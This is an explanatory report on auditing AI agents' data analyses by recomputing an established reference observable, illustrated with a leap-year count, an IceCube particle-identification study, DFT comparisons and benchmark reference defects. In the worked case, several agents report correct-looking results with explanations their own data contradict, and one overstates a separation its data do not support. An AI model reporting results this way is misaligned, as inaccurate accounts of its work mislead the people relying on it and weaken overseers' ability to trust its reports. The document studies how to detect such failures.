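# Auditing AI-generated analyses by recomputing results against a known correct observable

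## What it means to recompute a result against a known observable

An auditor can check a finding that an AI system reports by computing a *reference observable* from the same data and seeing whether the finding still holds. The system is usually an *agent*, a language model that runs code, reads the output and decides its own next steps. An *observable* is a quantity that anyone can compute from data by a stated rule, such as the average of a column or the fraction of photons that reach a detector within 1 nanosecond of the first. A reference observable is one that earlier work has established, and specialists accept, as a correct measure of what the agent claims. Its rule exists before the audit starts, but the auditor has to calculate its value on the data the agent analysed.

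The need for such a check has grown because agents now run whole analyses. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a system that takes only a plain-text research goal and produces a written report, with no human required in between. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), users can schedule an analysis to run unattended, and readers get a structured report instead of a transcript. *AdaLens* (2026) describes the raw process behind long-running analyses as difficult to follow. Volume is also a problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once, more than human referees can read in any reasonable time, according to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026).

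### The five steps

The leap-year rule provides an example small enough to work through by hand. Mughal and Bilal (2026) use it as the running example in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of how language models judge software. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose an agent receives a file of weather records, one for each year from 1801 to 2000, and reports that 50 of the records come from leap years.

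1. State the claim. The auditor writes down what the agent asserts in a form that a calculation can contradict: 50 leap years among these 200 records. For a statistical claim the wording also has to fix the population, the test and any correction for multiple comparisons. Eigner and colleagues freeze the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly swap a claim for an easier one.

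2. Choose the reference observable. Here it is the number of records whose year satisfies the full calendar rule, which is the same quantity that the agent tried to report. In other audits the agent has picked a measure of its own, and the auditor brings in a different, established one. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, did this with agents that tried to tell two kinds of particle apart in a simulated detector, and called the step a companion check.

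3. Compute it on the same data. The auditor applies the full rule to the agent's own 200 records and gets 49. With any other file, a difference could come from the records and would say little about the analysis.

4. Compare. Two counts agree or they don't. Two measured averages seldom agree to the last digit, so there the auditor needs a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as a match. If the agent claimed only that one group scores higher than another, the auditor compares the order.

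5. Decide. On a mismatch the auditor flags the finding, and a person looks at it before anyone relies on it. A match has a weaker effect. It removes one ground for suspicion, but as Eulig points out, a wrong explanation can pass such a check too, provided its predictions come out right wherever the auditor happens to test them.

The two counts differ over 1900, which the agent's code included because it tested only whether each year divides by 4. The difference between 49 and 50 does not by itself show which calculation is wrong, since the auditor's script could have the bug. The reason to trust the 49 is that the rule behind it is well established, so the audit depends mostly on step 2. Once an established observable exists, the rest is nearly mechanical. Eulig likewise says that the check suits replication work and known physics, but cannot help with a problem so new that nobody yet has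 the right observable.

### Three things that can be known

An auditor who calls an observable "known" may know the rule for computing it, the answer itself, or only some relation that the answer must obey. The check on the leap-year count is different in each case.

The rule lets the auditor check every record, even in files that nobody has analysed before, without anyone having published the number 49. A reference observable lets an auditor check results in the same way.

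An auditor who doesn't have the rule might still have an old almanac page that lists 1900 as an ordinary year. That listing is a *reference value*, a number or label already accepted as correct. The auditor compares it with the agent's label for 1900, "leap", and catches the error without calculating anything. But a reference value checks only its own case, and the auditor was lucky to have the one for 1900. The agent's shortcut gives the right label for 199 of the 200 years, so an almanac page for 1896 or 2000 would not have revealed the error.

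An auditor who has neither the leap-year rule nor an almanac may still know that every leap year must be divisible by 4, a condition Mughal and Bilal give as an example. All 50 of the agent's leap years meet it, so the faulty count passes. (An agent that had labelled 1902 a leap year would have failed.) A relation can also link two runs of the same program. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of how researchers test their code, describes a *metamorphic relation* as a statement of how a particular change to the input should change the output. For example, adding 400 to a year should leave its label unchanged. The divide-by-4 shortcut passes that test too. Relations are most useful when nobody knows the correct observable. When it is known, comparing the result against it is a more precise check.

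Measurement science has separate terms for the rule and the answer. JCGM, the international committee behind the official vocabulary of measurement, defines a *reference measurement procedure* as one that people accept as fit for judging the results of other procedures for the same kind of quantity. It defines a *reference quantity value* as a value used as a basis for comparison. According to a JCGM note, this can be the true value, which is unknown, or a conventional value, which is known, so an auditor always works with a conventional value. The note also lists a reference measurement procedure among the usual sources of a reference value. This fits the calendar case, where the rule yields the label for 1900 but can't be derived from that label.

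PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on evidence in company audits, describes three procedures that correspond fairly well to knowing an answer, a rule and a relation. In *confirmation*, an outside party such as a bank writes to the auditor directly. In *reperformance*, the auditor independently carries out a procedure that company staff carried out first. In *analytical procedures*, the auditor examines plausible relationships among the figures. The fit is loose for reperformance, because the accountant repeats the company's procedure, whereas someone auditing an agent's analysis with a reference observable may replace the agent's measure altogether. The standard also rates evidence that the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, which is a reason not to ask the agent for the value in step 3.

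### Re-execution, recomputation, reproduction and replication

An auditor who reruns the agent's original code on the original data will get 50 again. This check, called *re-execution*, tests whether the report follows from the code. It would expose an agent that had written 55 in its summary or had never run the script. It can't expose the missing exception for 1900, because the same code runs both times. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026) makes the general point that successful execution does not establish that an analysis answers the intended scientific question.

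*Recomputation* means calculating the reference observable, or the quantity the agent reported, without relying on the original analysis. The auditor's fresh script with the full calendar rule is an example. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, calls computational physics a natural testbed for recomputation because an auditor can recompute numerical claims against the same physics. Huang's "audit by execution" is recomputation rather than re-execution, despite its name, because the agents read a published paper, plan their own calculations, run them from scratch and compare the results with the paper's.

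Re-execution and recomputation often appear in the same instruction. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a reviewing model receives each research report with the raw records and is told to re-run the analysis, recompute the statistical intervals independently, and check every sentence against the records. The first task is re-execution and the second is recomputation. The third requires no new calculation and shows whether the text matches the records, but not whether the records are sound. A reviewer could complete any one of these tasks without learning anything about the other two.

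The usual authority for the remaining two terms is the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). It defines *reproducibility* as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines *replicability* as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. An auditor who re-executes an analysis has therefore reproduced its results only if the new results agree with the originals. Replication hardly applies to leap years, which do not vary from one sample to the next, but for a drug trial it would mean recruiting new patients.

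Recomputation uses the original data, as reproduction does, but not the original code, so it fits neither definition. It takes less work than a replication because nobody has to collect new data. It also tests the result more thoroughly than a reproduction, because an error in the agent's code can't carry over directly into the second calculation. But errors in the data affect both calculations. If the weather station mislabelled a record, the agent and the auditor will both count the wrong year.

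The literature uses these terms inconsistently. The National Academies found that some fields use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, tied "replicability" to the reuse of an author's own digital materials and "reproducibility" to work with entirely new ones, which reverses the definitions above. The National Academies also write of a second researcher "recomputing" results with the first researcher's data and code, which this report calls re-execution. When somebody claims to have reproduced a finding, it helps to ask whose data and code they used.

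The same report uses archery to explain why repetition alone does little to show that a result is accurate. Arrows can land in a tight cluster at the edge of the target, and a person who doesn't know where the bull's eye is can't tell that they missed. Accuracy, the National Academies write, "can be judged only in relation to a known standard of truth," so the fact that the agent's script returns 50 on every run doesn't establish that 50 is correct.

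### The test oracle

Software testers faced this difficulty decades before there were AI agents to audit. To check a program's output for a given input, a tester needs some way of knowing the right output, called a *test oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and trace the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. In a later passage, reprinted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden describes the oracle as a mechanism external to the program, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the requirements. The *oracle problem* is that for most real programs nobody has the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

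Barr and colleagues also give a formal version, which helps classify the leap-year checks. Let *a* be an observed behaviour, such as "input 1900, output leap". An oracle *D* maps behaviours to true or false, and it may be partial, giving no verdict on some of them. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that judges every behaviour correctly. Then *D* is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything correct. The full calendar rule is both. The condition that leap years must be divisible by 4 is complete, since every correct label satisfies it, but unsound, since it accepts "1900, leap". The almanac page for 1900 is sound and complete for that year but gives no verdict on the other 199.

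For the calendar, *D* and *G* coincide because the rule defines a leap year. Barr and colleagues warn that this is rare, because nobody has the ground truth outside the most trivial cases, and in general no oracle is both sound and complete. An auditor of a real data analysis works with a reference observable that a field has tested and come to trust. Such an observable is a much weaker standard than *G*, and it may be reliable only over some range of conditions.

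How much less depends on where the trust comes from. Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by their *source of authority*, meaning whatever one would cite to defend a verdict. They distinguish seven sources, including a written specification from outside the program, such as the calendar rule, and a separate implementation of the same task. An oracle can also take the existing code as its authority. It then accepts whatever the code does now, so it catches later changes but misses bugs already present. Re-execution misses those bugs too. An oracle can also rely only on what a language model learned in training. In the 83 studies they reviewed, just over half of the oracles reached their verdicts without any specification.

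They argue for their ordering of the sources on conceptual grounds, without measured error rates, and concede that a defective specification can deserve less trust than a well-tested second program. The distinction still matters in practice when somebody contests a verdict. An auditor who applied the calendar rule can show it to the agent's defenders, who can then apply it to 1900 themselves, while an auditor who asked another language model whether 50 sounded right can show only that model's answer.

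## A worked case: telling muons from electrons in a simulated detector

An agent may measure something that resembles the established quantity but differs from it. This happened in Eulig's study of particle identification, which is simple enough to follow photon by photon. Eulig gave coding agents a simulated light sensor buried in ice and asked whether photon arrival times at that sensor can distinguish muons from electrons. Three of the agents found a real numerical difference between muons and electrons but explained it with physics inconsistent with the same photon data.

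### The sensor and the reference observable

The setting comes from IceCube, a neutrino telescope at the South Pole with 5,160 light sensors frozen into a cubic kilometre of ice. When a neutrino hits the ice, it can produce a charged particle such as an electron or a muon, the electron's heavier relative. A charged particle that moves faster than light travels in ice emits a bluish flash called *Cherenkov light*, which the sensors record. Identifying the particle helps physicists work out which type of neutrino arrived. When many sensors detect light, physicists can tell the two particles apart by the shape of the pattern, since a muon leaves a long track and an electron a compact blob. At low energies, only a few sensors detect light, so the shape is hard to make out.

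Timing can help because the two particles make their light differently. A muon at these energies crosses 100 metres or more of ice and emits light all the way, at a fixed angle of about 42 degrees to its path. Only a short stretch of the track lies at the right angle to light the sensor directly, so the direct photons arrive almost together, in a sharp front. An electron starts to radiate high-energy photons as soon as it enters the ice. These turn into pairs of electrons and positrons, which radiate in turn, and the result is a *shower* of particles a few metres long. Its light builds up over several nanoseconds and leaves in many directions, so no sharp front reaches the sensor. (It is tempting to think that light from such a compact source must arrive all at once. But light in ice covers only about 22 centimetres in a nanosecond, so on this scale a few metres is a long way.)

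The reference observable turns the sharp front into a number. For a time window W,

f_early(W) = (photons that arrive less than W after the first) ÷ (all photons in the event)

An *event* here is everything the sensor records from one particle. The first photon counts as early by definition. If the physics above is right, muons should score higher than electrons when W is small.

Some support for this comes from real particles. *Pulse Shape Particle Identification by a Single Large Hemispherical Photo-Multiplier Tube* (Samani, Mandalia and colleagues, 2019) describes a test at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, in which a beam of electrons and pions passed through a tank of water with one IceCube light sensor floating in it. Pions, like muons, lose energy slowly and start no such shower. The shape of the sensor's pulse was enough to statistically separate electrons with an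 energy of 2 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) from pions with 8 GeV. *WavePID* (Eulig, 2025) simulated the early-photon fraction in ice for 80 GeV particles, using a 3-nanosecond window. The fraction was higher for muons than for electrons at every distance studied.

*WavePID*, IceCube's own paper on the method (Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), found limits to that result. The 3-nanosecond window separated the particles at 50 and 80 GeV at every distance, and worked best at 15 to 30 metres. With a 14-nanosecond window, which suits a real sensor better, the separation weakened below about 20 metres, and at 10 GeV it disappeared. The rule's performance therefore depends heavily on the window length, W. Eulig's audit used 1 nanosecond, which is shorter than the 3.3-nanosecond interval between a real IceCube sensor's samples. This works in a simulation because the simulator records the exact arrival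 time of every photon.

Eulig was also closely involved in establishing the observable. IceCube's *WavePID*, a news article on the collaboration's paper, names Eulig as the study lead. The Fermilab measurement provides more independent support, although it used water instead of ice, pions instead of muons, and beams of two different energies.

### The 28 episodes

In each run, or *episode*, an agent received a written prompt, the simulator (built with Geant4, a standard program for tracking particles through matter) and the ability to run Python code. It worked without human intervention until it produced a final report. The agent could run up to six simulations of 50 events each, typically one per particle type at each of three distances between 10 and 25 metres, with the energy fixed at 40 GeV. The prompts asked for a method that would work on real data, where a sensor typically yields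 only about ten pulses per event.

Eulig ran 20 episodes with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, five for each of four prompts. Another eight used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one episode per model and prompt. The prompts differed in how much help they gave:

| Prompt | What the agent received | Opus 4.6 episodes that chose f_early with a narrow window | Opus 4.6 episodes with a wrong mechanism | Gemini episodes with a wrong mechanism |
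|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The research question alone | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | The question and five compulsory steps, one of them a self-critique | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The formula for f_early and the physics behind it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Two suggested observables, one with a false prediction attached | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The "wrong mechanism" columns count episodes that Eulig labels *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. An episode gets this label if it passes an outcome check but the agent's explanation fails. It passes the check if the separation the agent demonstrated reappears when Eulig recomputes it from the agent's data. The explanation fails if the agent's own data contradict it, or if the agent states it as a rule for all distances and the rule fails at one of them in its own data. An agent that offers no explanation can't get the label,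 however poor its method.

By this rule, the label fits 4 of the 20 Opus episodes and 3 of the 8 Gemini episodes. The abstract on the conference website gives an earlier count of 4 of 8 for Gemini. The extra episode is probably one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, under Prompt A, claimed that the two particles were almost completely separated at 10 metres. Eulig recomputed the separation from that run and got an AUC of 0.56. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event of one kind scores above a randomly chosen event of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) The final paper classes this episode as a detectable failure because recomputing the reported result is enough to show that it is wrong, although the explanation was unsupported too.

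### Episodes 2, 3 and 5

The companion check applies to episodes 2, 3 and 5, all with Opus 4.6 under the open-ended Prompt A. The three agents put different measures first in their reports: the skewness of the arrival times, the number of hits and the median pulse time. But each also computed its own early fraction, the share of an event's photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25 per cent of the time between the first and last photon. Each agent based its physical explanation on this fraction.

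This resembles f_early(1 ns), but the length of the window in the agents' version varies from event to event with the arrival time of the last photon, instead of always being 1 nanosecond.

On the agents' own events at 10 metres, 150 for each particle, the two versions put the particles in opposite orders:

| Average score at 10 metres | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|
| Relative window (first 20–25% of each event's time range) | 0.69 | 0.92 |
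| f_early(1 ns) | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The agents attributed the first row to the compactness of the electron's shower. The report from episode 2 says that "electron events concentrate photons in the leading edge at close range". The second row contradicts this, because muons have a larger share of their light in the first nanosecond than electrons do. The same is true at 17 metres, where the share is 0.28 for muons and 0.14 for electrons. None of the three agents calculated these shares, although they already had the necessary data.

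Eulig traces the agents' signal to the number of photons. At 10 metres, the median electron event has 114 photons and the median muon event has 14. An event with 114 photons is much more likely to include one that scattered through the ice and arrived very late. A single late photon stretches the event's time range, so the first quarter of that range is long enough to include most of the light.

A made-up pair of events shows the effect. The muon event has five photons, which arrive at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 12 and 20 nanoseconds. The electron event has twenty photons. Three arrive within the first nanosecond, the next sixteen arrive one every half nanosecond from 1.5 to 9 nanoseconds, and the last arrives at 60 nanoseconds.

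The muon event lasts 20 nanoseconds, so its first quarter ends at 5 nanoseconds and contains three of the five photons, a score of 0.60. The electron event lasts 60 nanoseconds, so its first quarter ends at 15 nanoseconds and contains 19 of the 20 photons, all but the straggler, a score of 0.95. The relative window makes the electron look like the particle with the sharp front. But f_early(1 ns) is still higher for the muon, at 0.60 (3 of 5 photons), than for the electron, at 0.15 (3 of 20).

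Without the straggler, the electron event shortens from 60 nanoseconds to 9. Its first quarter then ends at 2.25 nanoseconds and holds only 5 of the 19 remaining photons, so the event's relative score falls from 0.95 to 0.26. The last photon had produced most of a score meant to describe the event's beginning. f_early(1 ns) hardly changes, rising from 0.15 to 0.16. Eulig ran a similar test on the simulated data by cutting the latest 5 per cent of photons from every event, and f_early(1 ns) stayed essentially the same.

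The real data provide another test of this account. If the compact shower caused the agents' signal, there is no obvious reason for it to vanish when the photon counts become equal. At 25 metres, both particles produce only about four photons per event, and the relative window gives 0.51 for each. In a larger pool of about 500 events per particle, from the episodes under Prompts C and D, the order at 25 metres reverses, with muons at 0.53 and electrons at 0.48. The three agents noticed that their signal faded with distance and limited their claims accordingly, but they didn't connect the fading to the photon counts.

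The reference observable also depends partly on photon counts. Because the first photon always counts as early, it contributes 1/14, or 0.07, to the score of a typical muon event and less than 0.01 to that of a typical electron event. This is small compared with the gap between 0.37 and 0.17, but it matters more at 25 metres, where the first of four photons guarantees a score of at least 0.25. Muons scored higher than electrons in every run at 10, 17 and 20 metres, but the order became unreliable at 25 metres, where electrons scored higher in 11 of 26 runs.

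### Computing the observable and choosing it

All five Opus agents that received the formula under Prompt C computed f_early correctly and reported that it becomes statistically unreliable at 25 metres. None of the five agents that received only the research question chose f_early. Of the two not yet described, one chose the skewness of the arrival times and the other chose the number of photons.

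The contrast is sharp even with five episodes on each side, but the tasks are very unequal. Prompt C describes the physics, gives the formula and suggests that muons may score higher, so an agent only has to carry out the instructions. The result is still useful for an audit, because an agent that can't be relied on to find the right observable may be able to compute one that a specialist has named. In this study, computing the observable was easier than finding it.

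Prompt B tested whether a more disciplined procedure could replace that knowledge. It required the agent to plan its plots, run the simulations, look again at the results, and write a section on what could be wrong before drawing conclusions. It also told the agent to try several values wherever an observable depended on a time window. Even so, none of the five Opus agents chose f_early with a narrow window. Only the agent in episode 7 kept a timing measure, the share of photons in the first 20 nanoseconds.

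The made-up events show why that is too wide:

| Window W | Muon event | Electron event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ns | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 5 ns | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 ns | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 ns | 0.80 | 0.95 |

At 5 nanoseconds the shower has nearly caught up with the muon, and at 10 it has overtaken it. The real distributions are less extreme, but a 20-nanosecond window is long enough for much of the electron's slower light to arrive.

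The other four agents dropped timing when they reached the self-critique. Three used the number of photons instead, and one used a standard statistical method for combining several measurements into one score. Photon count separates the simulated particles well, with 114 photons against 14 at 10 metres. But it doesn't answer the question, which was about arrival times, and it would be much harder to use in a real detector, where a bright flash may only mean that the particle was more energetic or closer.

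Most of these agents avoided a wrong explanation by choosing a measure that needed no explanation, so the zero for Prompt B in the first table is poor evidence that the five steps improved their physics. Both Gemini models received the same steps and still gave a wrong explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did measure the share of photons in a time interval, but the interval ran from 50 to 150 nanoseconds, which was far too coarse to show a leading edge.

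Prompt D supplied the wrong idea from the start. It suggested that electrons should give more early light because their shower is compact, which is almost the explanation that the three agents under Prompt A had arrived at by themselves. All five Opus agents computed f_early, saw that the prediction failed and rejected it. Given the right quantity to compute, then, they could recognise the mistake. (One of them, in episode 19, went on to defend a different observable with a physical argument that its own data contradict. That episode and the three Gemini cases failed another test, the regime-shift check, which tries out the agent's own rule at a different distance.)

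### Did the agents say anything false?

The three agents could defend their results on the grounds that the auditor computed a different quantity. The report from episode 5 states that "electrons have a higher early fraction than muons", which is true for the early fraction that this agent defined. Muons can still have the higher value of the auditor's quantity. In the leap-year audit, by contrast, the agent and the auditor counted the same thing, so 50 and 49 could not both be right.

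Eulig answers that the agents did more than rank the two particles. On Eulig's reading, all three took the higher electron score as a sign that the compact shower gives a sharper leading edge. That claim concerns the first moments of the flash, so the arrival of the last photon has no bearing on it. f_early(1 ns) measures those first moments directly, and it is higher for muons.

This is convincing for episodes 2 and 3, whose reports both state explicitly that electrons concentrate their photons in the leading edge. It is less convincing for episode 5, at least judging by the sentence Eulig quotes, which mentions only an early fraction. If that agent meant only the fraction as it had defined it, the companion check refutes a claim the agent didn't make.

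The result of the audit therefore depends on how the auditor words the claim in step 1. Suppose the auditor had written "at 10 metres, the share of photons in the first quarter of the event is higher for electrons". Recalculating that share from scratch would have confirmed the claim, and so would rerunning the agent's script. The auditor checks f_early and finds a mismatch only if the claim is worded as "electrons have the sharper leading edge". Someone who checks the numbers in a report but ignores the explanation next to them would have approved all three.

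The mismatch showed that the leading-edge explanation was wrong, but Eulig couldn't tell from two opposite averages why the relative window favoured electrons. To find out, Eulig had to look at the photon counts and at what happens when they become equal. In an ordinary audit, the person who reviews the flagged finding would do this work.

### Limits, and the evidence from newer models

The companion check flagged the three relative-window episodes and the regime-shift check flagged the other four, so together they caught all seven. Eulig warns against reading this as a detection rate, because the checks were designed after the episodes were labeled. A check designed around known failures will usually find them. The result also doesn't show how often the same checks would flag a sound analysis. Measuring either rate would require finalizing the checks before applying them to new episodes.

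All the episodes come from one simulator at one energy. Eulig alone decided which ones fit the label, knowing what each agent had concluded. Episode 5 is debatable, which suggests that a second annotator might have decided some cases differently. Anyone can recompute the numbers behind each decision, since Eulig has released the simulation output and the script for the regime-shift check. The labels also rest on the explanations in the final reports, and Eulig did not test whether these match the reasoning that led each agent to its choice.

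Five episodes per prompt are enough to show that the failure happens, but too few to estimate how common it is. The Gemini results include only one episode for each model and prompt. Those agents also ran in a different software environment from the Opus agents, so a difference between the two families could come from either the models or the environment.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The closest evidence comes from tests in other settings with separate scores for predictions and explanations. *EurekaBench* (2026), for example, has 26 problems in which an agent must find the mechanism behind some initial observations. The agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47.4 per cent on predictive accuracy, almost level with the human scientists' 48.8 per cent, but 42.4 per cent on scientific insight, compared with 69.7 per cent for the humans. The benchmark also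 tests whether a proposed mechanism respects basic scientific constraints. GPT-6 Astra failed that test on 10 of the 26 problems, the other six agents failed on more than half, and the humans failed on none.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) uses synthetic worlds whose hidden laws the testers control. In some trials, agents made good predictions from a wrong mechanism, while in others they found the right mechanism but predicted badly. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents fixed systems that they could not explain. Some had the evidence they needed to identify the cause and still drew the wrong conclusion, much like the three agents that had every arrival time but never counted the photons in the first nanosecond.

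These results make it unlikely that wrong explanations for results that looked right were limited to Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5. They don't show whether a newer model would still choose a relative window, or whether recomputing an established observable would catch its mistakes as well as it did here.

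## Choosing the reference and deciding what counts as a match

Eulig could use an observable that physicists had already tested on real particles. Most auditors have to find a reference first and then decide how large a difference from it counts as a mismatch. A mistake in either choice can lead them to reject a sound analysis or accept a faulty one.

### Where references come from

An exact solution is the most trustworthy reference, because anyone can check the mathematics behind it. In the standard textbook model, for example, the energy levels of a hydrogen atom are −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. If an agent has written a program that computes atomic energy levels numerically, the auditor can run it on hydrogen and compare every digit it prints with the exact solution. But exact solutions exist mostly for simple cases. Helium has only one more electron than hydrogen,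 and no such formula exists for it. A program that gets hydrogen right may still mishandle the repulsion between helium's two electrons, because hydrogen has only one electron and so can't test that part of the calculation.

When no exact solution exists for a problem of the right complexity, the auditor can make one by working backwards. In a *manufactured solution*, the auditor chooses the answer first and then derives the problem that it solves. Suppose an agent's program solves the equation

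−u″(x) + u(x) = f(x)

for an unknown function u between x = 0 and x = 1, with u equal to zero at both ends. The auditor picks u(x) = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends. Differentiating it twice gives −π² sin(πx), so the left side of the equation comes to (π² + 1) sin(πx). The auditor feeds the program this expression as f and looks at whether sin(πx) comes back.

It won't come back exactly, because the program replaces the second derivative with differences between neighbouring grid points. With the usual three-point formula, the error should fall to about a quarter each time the grid spacing halves. The table gives the error at x = 0.5, where the right answer is 1, for a correct program and for one whose author forgot the "+ u(x)" term:

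| Grid spacing | Error of the correct program | Error of the program without the u term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.110 |
| 0.05 | 0.0019 | 0.104 |

The faulty program's result stays about 10 per cent too high however fine the grid becomes. This test is good at finding such bugs, but it only shows that the program solves the equation it was written for. If the agent chose the wrong equation, a solution manufactured from that equation won't reveal the mistake. The nearest equivalent for a data analysis is to plant an effect of known size in synthetic records and see whether the agent's code recovers it.

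A third source is agreement among established programs. The best-developed example comes from density functional theory (DFT), a widely used method for calculating the properties of solids and molecules from quantum mechanics. Nobody knows the exact form of one part of the electrons' interaction energy, so users pick an approximation for it, called a functional. This choice completes the equations, so every program using the same functional should give the same answer. In practice, even for silicon, programs with the same functional have differed from one another by about as much as they differed from experiment.

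*Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) reported the first systematic comparison of such calculations. A group of 69 developers and expert users ran 40 methods from 15 programs on crystals of 71 elements. They had no absolute reference, so they compared the methods in pairs. Each method produced a curve of energy against volume for each crystal. For each pair, the group aligned the two curves at their lowest points and calculated the root-mean-square difference between the curves over volumes within 6 per cent of equilibrium. Most of the recent methods agreed with each other about as well as different high-precision experiments do, while older ones did noticeably worse.

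Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023), in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*, extended the comparison to 960 crystals, ten for each of the first 96 elements. They ran two programs that treat all the electrons explicitly, averaged the results into a reference, and used the difference between the two to estimate the reference's precision. The two programs' equilibrium volumes differed by less than 0.1 per cent for 93 per cent of the crystals, and by more than 0.3 per cent for only five crystals. They then tested nine faster approaches, which treat only the outer electrons explicitly, against the reference.

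Agreement of this kind shows that the programs solve the same equations correctly, but not that the equations describe the material, since two programs with the same functional share its errors. Bosoni and colleagues measure precision, meaning agreement between programs, and leave accuracy, meaning agreement with experiment, to other work. Most of their 960 crystals aren't stable in nature. An auditor could therefore use the dataset to check whether an agent ran a DFT calculation properly, but not to check its prediction about a real crystal. The two reference programs also use the same general numerical method, so they could share a weakness that a program using a different method would expose.

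Published values are the easiest references to find, but they are often the hardest to interpret. Comparing a result with a laboratory measurement tests the agent's theory and its arithmetic together, so a mismatch could come from either. A published calculation depends on settings that the publication may not state. Bosoni and colleagues give an extreme example, erbium in a diamond-like structure. DFT programs usually blur the boundary between filled and empty electron states, a technique called smearing, to make the calculation more stable. For this crystal, the type and amount of smearing determine which of two very different volumes has the lowest energy. An agent's calculation and a published one could therefore both be done correctly and still disagree badly. The published value can also be wrong, as in the tungsten disulfide case under "What recomputation catches", where it was the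 outlier.

### References that rejected correct work

SciCode is a benchmark of programming problems that scientists wrote from real research. Each problem consists of several subproblems, and a test compares the output of a model's code with a stored reference answer. By mid-2026 the strongest models were all solving around 60 per cent of subproblems. To find out why, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, re-derived the answers to all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. They dropped one problem because its instructions didn't determine a single answer, and corrected the 262 defects in the other 64. Of these defects, 192 made correct solutions fail, and those 192 were spread across 58 problems.

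The team classed 177 of the 262 defects as scientific, meaning that someone needs to know the physics or mathematics to notice them. They fall into seven types:

| Type of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated convention | 77 | A standard way of splitting a matrix into two factors can include or skip a last step that only flips some signs. Both versions are valid, but the test accepted one. |
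| Wrong reference answer | 33 | A sign error in a formula for rotations produced a matrix that changes the length of what it rotates. |
| Dependence on random numbers | 22 | A simulation of helium passed only if it drew the same sequence of random numbers as the reference. |
| Test that can't separate right from wrong | 14 | A symmetrical starting vector made a six-step procedure break down early, so the test never exercised the later steps. |
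| Tolerance too tight | 13 | A test allowed a relative difference of only 10⁻¹⁵, so ordinary rounding made correct programs fail. |
| Contradiction between task and reference | 9 | The instructions for an optical filter excluded the boundary frequency, but the reference answer included it. |
| Answer that nobody can reproduce | 9 | No standard method gave the stored answer for a laser beam passing through lenses, and a later subproblem contradicted it. |

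The other 85 were slips in text or code. In 29, a function's stated inputs or outputs didn't match its description, and in 20, some text or a constant was missing, such as part of the numerical value of Planck's constant. Sixteen were references to steps that didn't exist, 12 were broken tests (one had a misplaced parenthesis), and eight were typing errors such as "fcous" for "focus".

The most common type of mistake is also the one an auditor is most likely to repeat. The scientist who wrote the matrix problem had a correct answer and a correct rule, but didn't say which of two correct answers the test expected. An auditor who compares an agent's result with a recomputed value can make the same mistake by not specifying the sign convention, the unit, or whether counting starts at zero or one.

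Another group of references had gone out of date. When Hu and colleagues reran the original reference code unchanged, five sets of answers no longer matched the stored ones because the software libraries had changed. They didn't count these among the 262 defects. On four of the five, all four models with matched runs went from failing to passing once the stored answers were updated. An auditor who stores a reference value should therefore store the software versions with it.

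After the corrections, the scores of twelve models rose from 45–60 per cent of subproblems to 84–98 per cent. That rise overstates the effect of bad reference answers and tolerances, because the corrected instructions also gave the models information that the originals had left out. To separate the two effects, the team graded the models' original outputs against the corrected tests. This regrading accounted for between 20 and 35 per cent of the gain in the four models with complete figures. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 160 correct subproblems to 200 out of 287, and reached 273 only when it answered again from the clarified instructions. The team considers the regrading figures slightly too low, because some corrections changed the form in which a function had to return its answer. The team also did all the reviewing itself, so no outsider has tested its judgement of what counts as a defect.

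Only eight of the defects made a test too lenient. This may partly reflect how people find defects, since they complain when a correct solution fails but don't notice when a wrong one passes.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from longer work, using 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. An agent has up to ten hours to do the research and write a paper. A program then compares the agent's numbers with withheld reference values, and a second agent grades the work against a list of criteria. The physicists who set the tasks reviewed all 168 trials by GPT-6 Astra, and a central team checked their reports against the records.

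They concluded that the grading had wrongly failed nine trials. Correcting these raised the number of passes from 25 to 34, or from 14.9 to 20.2 per cent. The nine trials were only about 6 per cent of the 143 failures, but an auditor should also compare them with the 34 sound trials, of which the grading had rejected 26 per cent. When most of the work under audit is faulty, a check can be right about nearly all its rejections and still reject a large share of the sound work.

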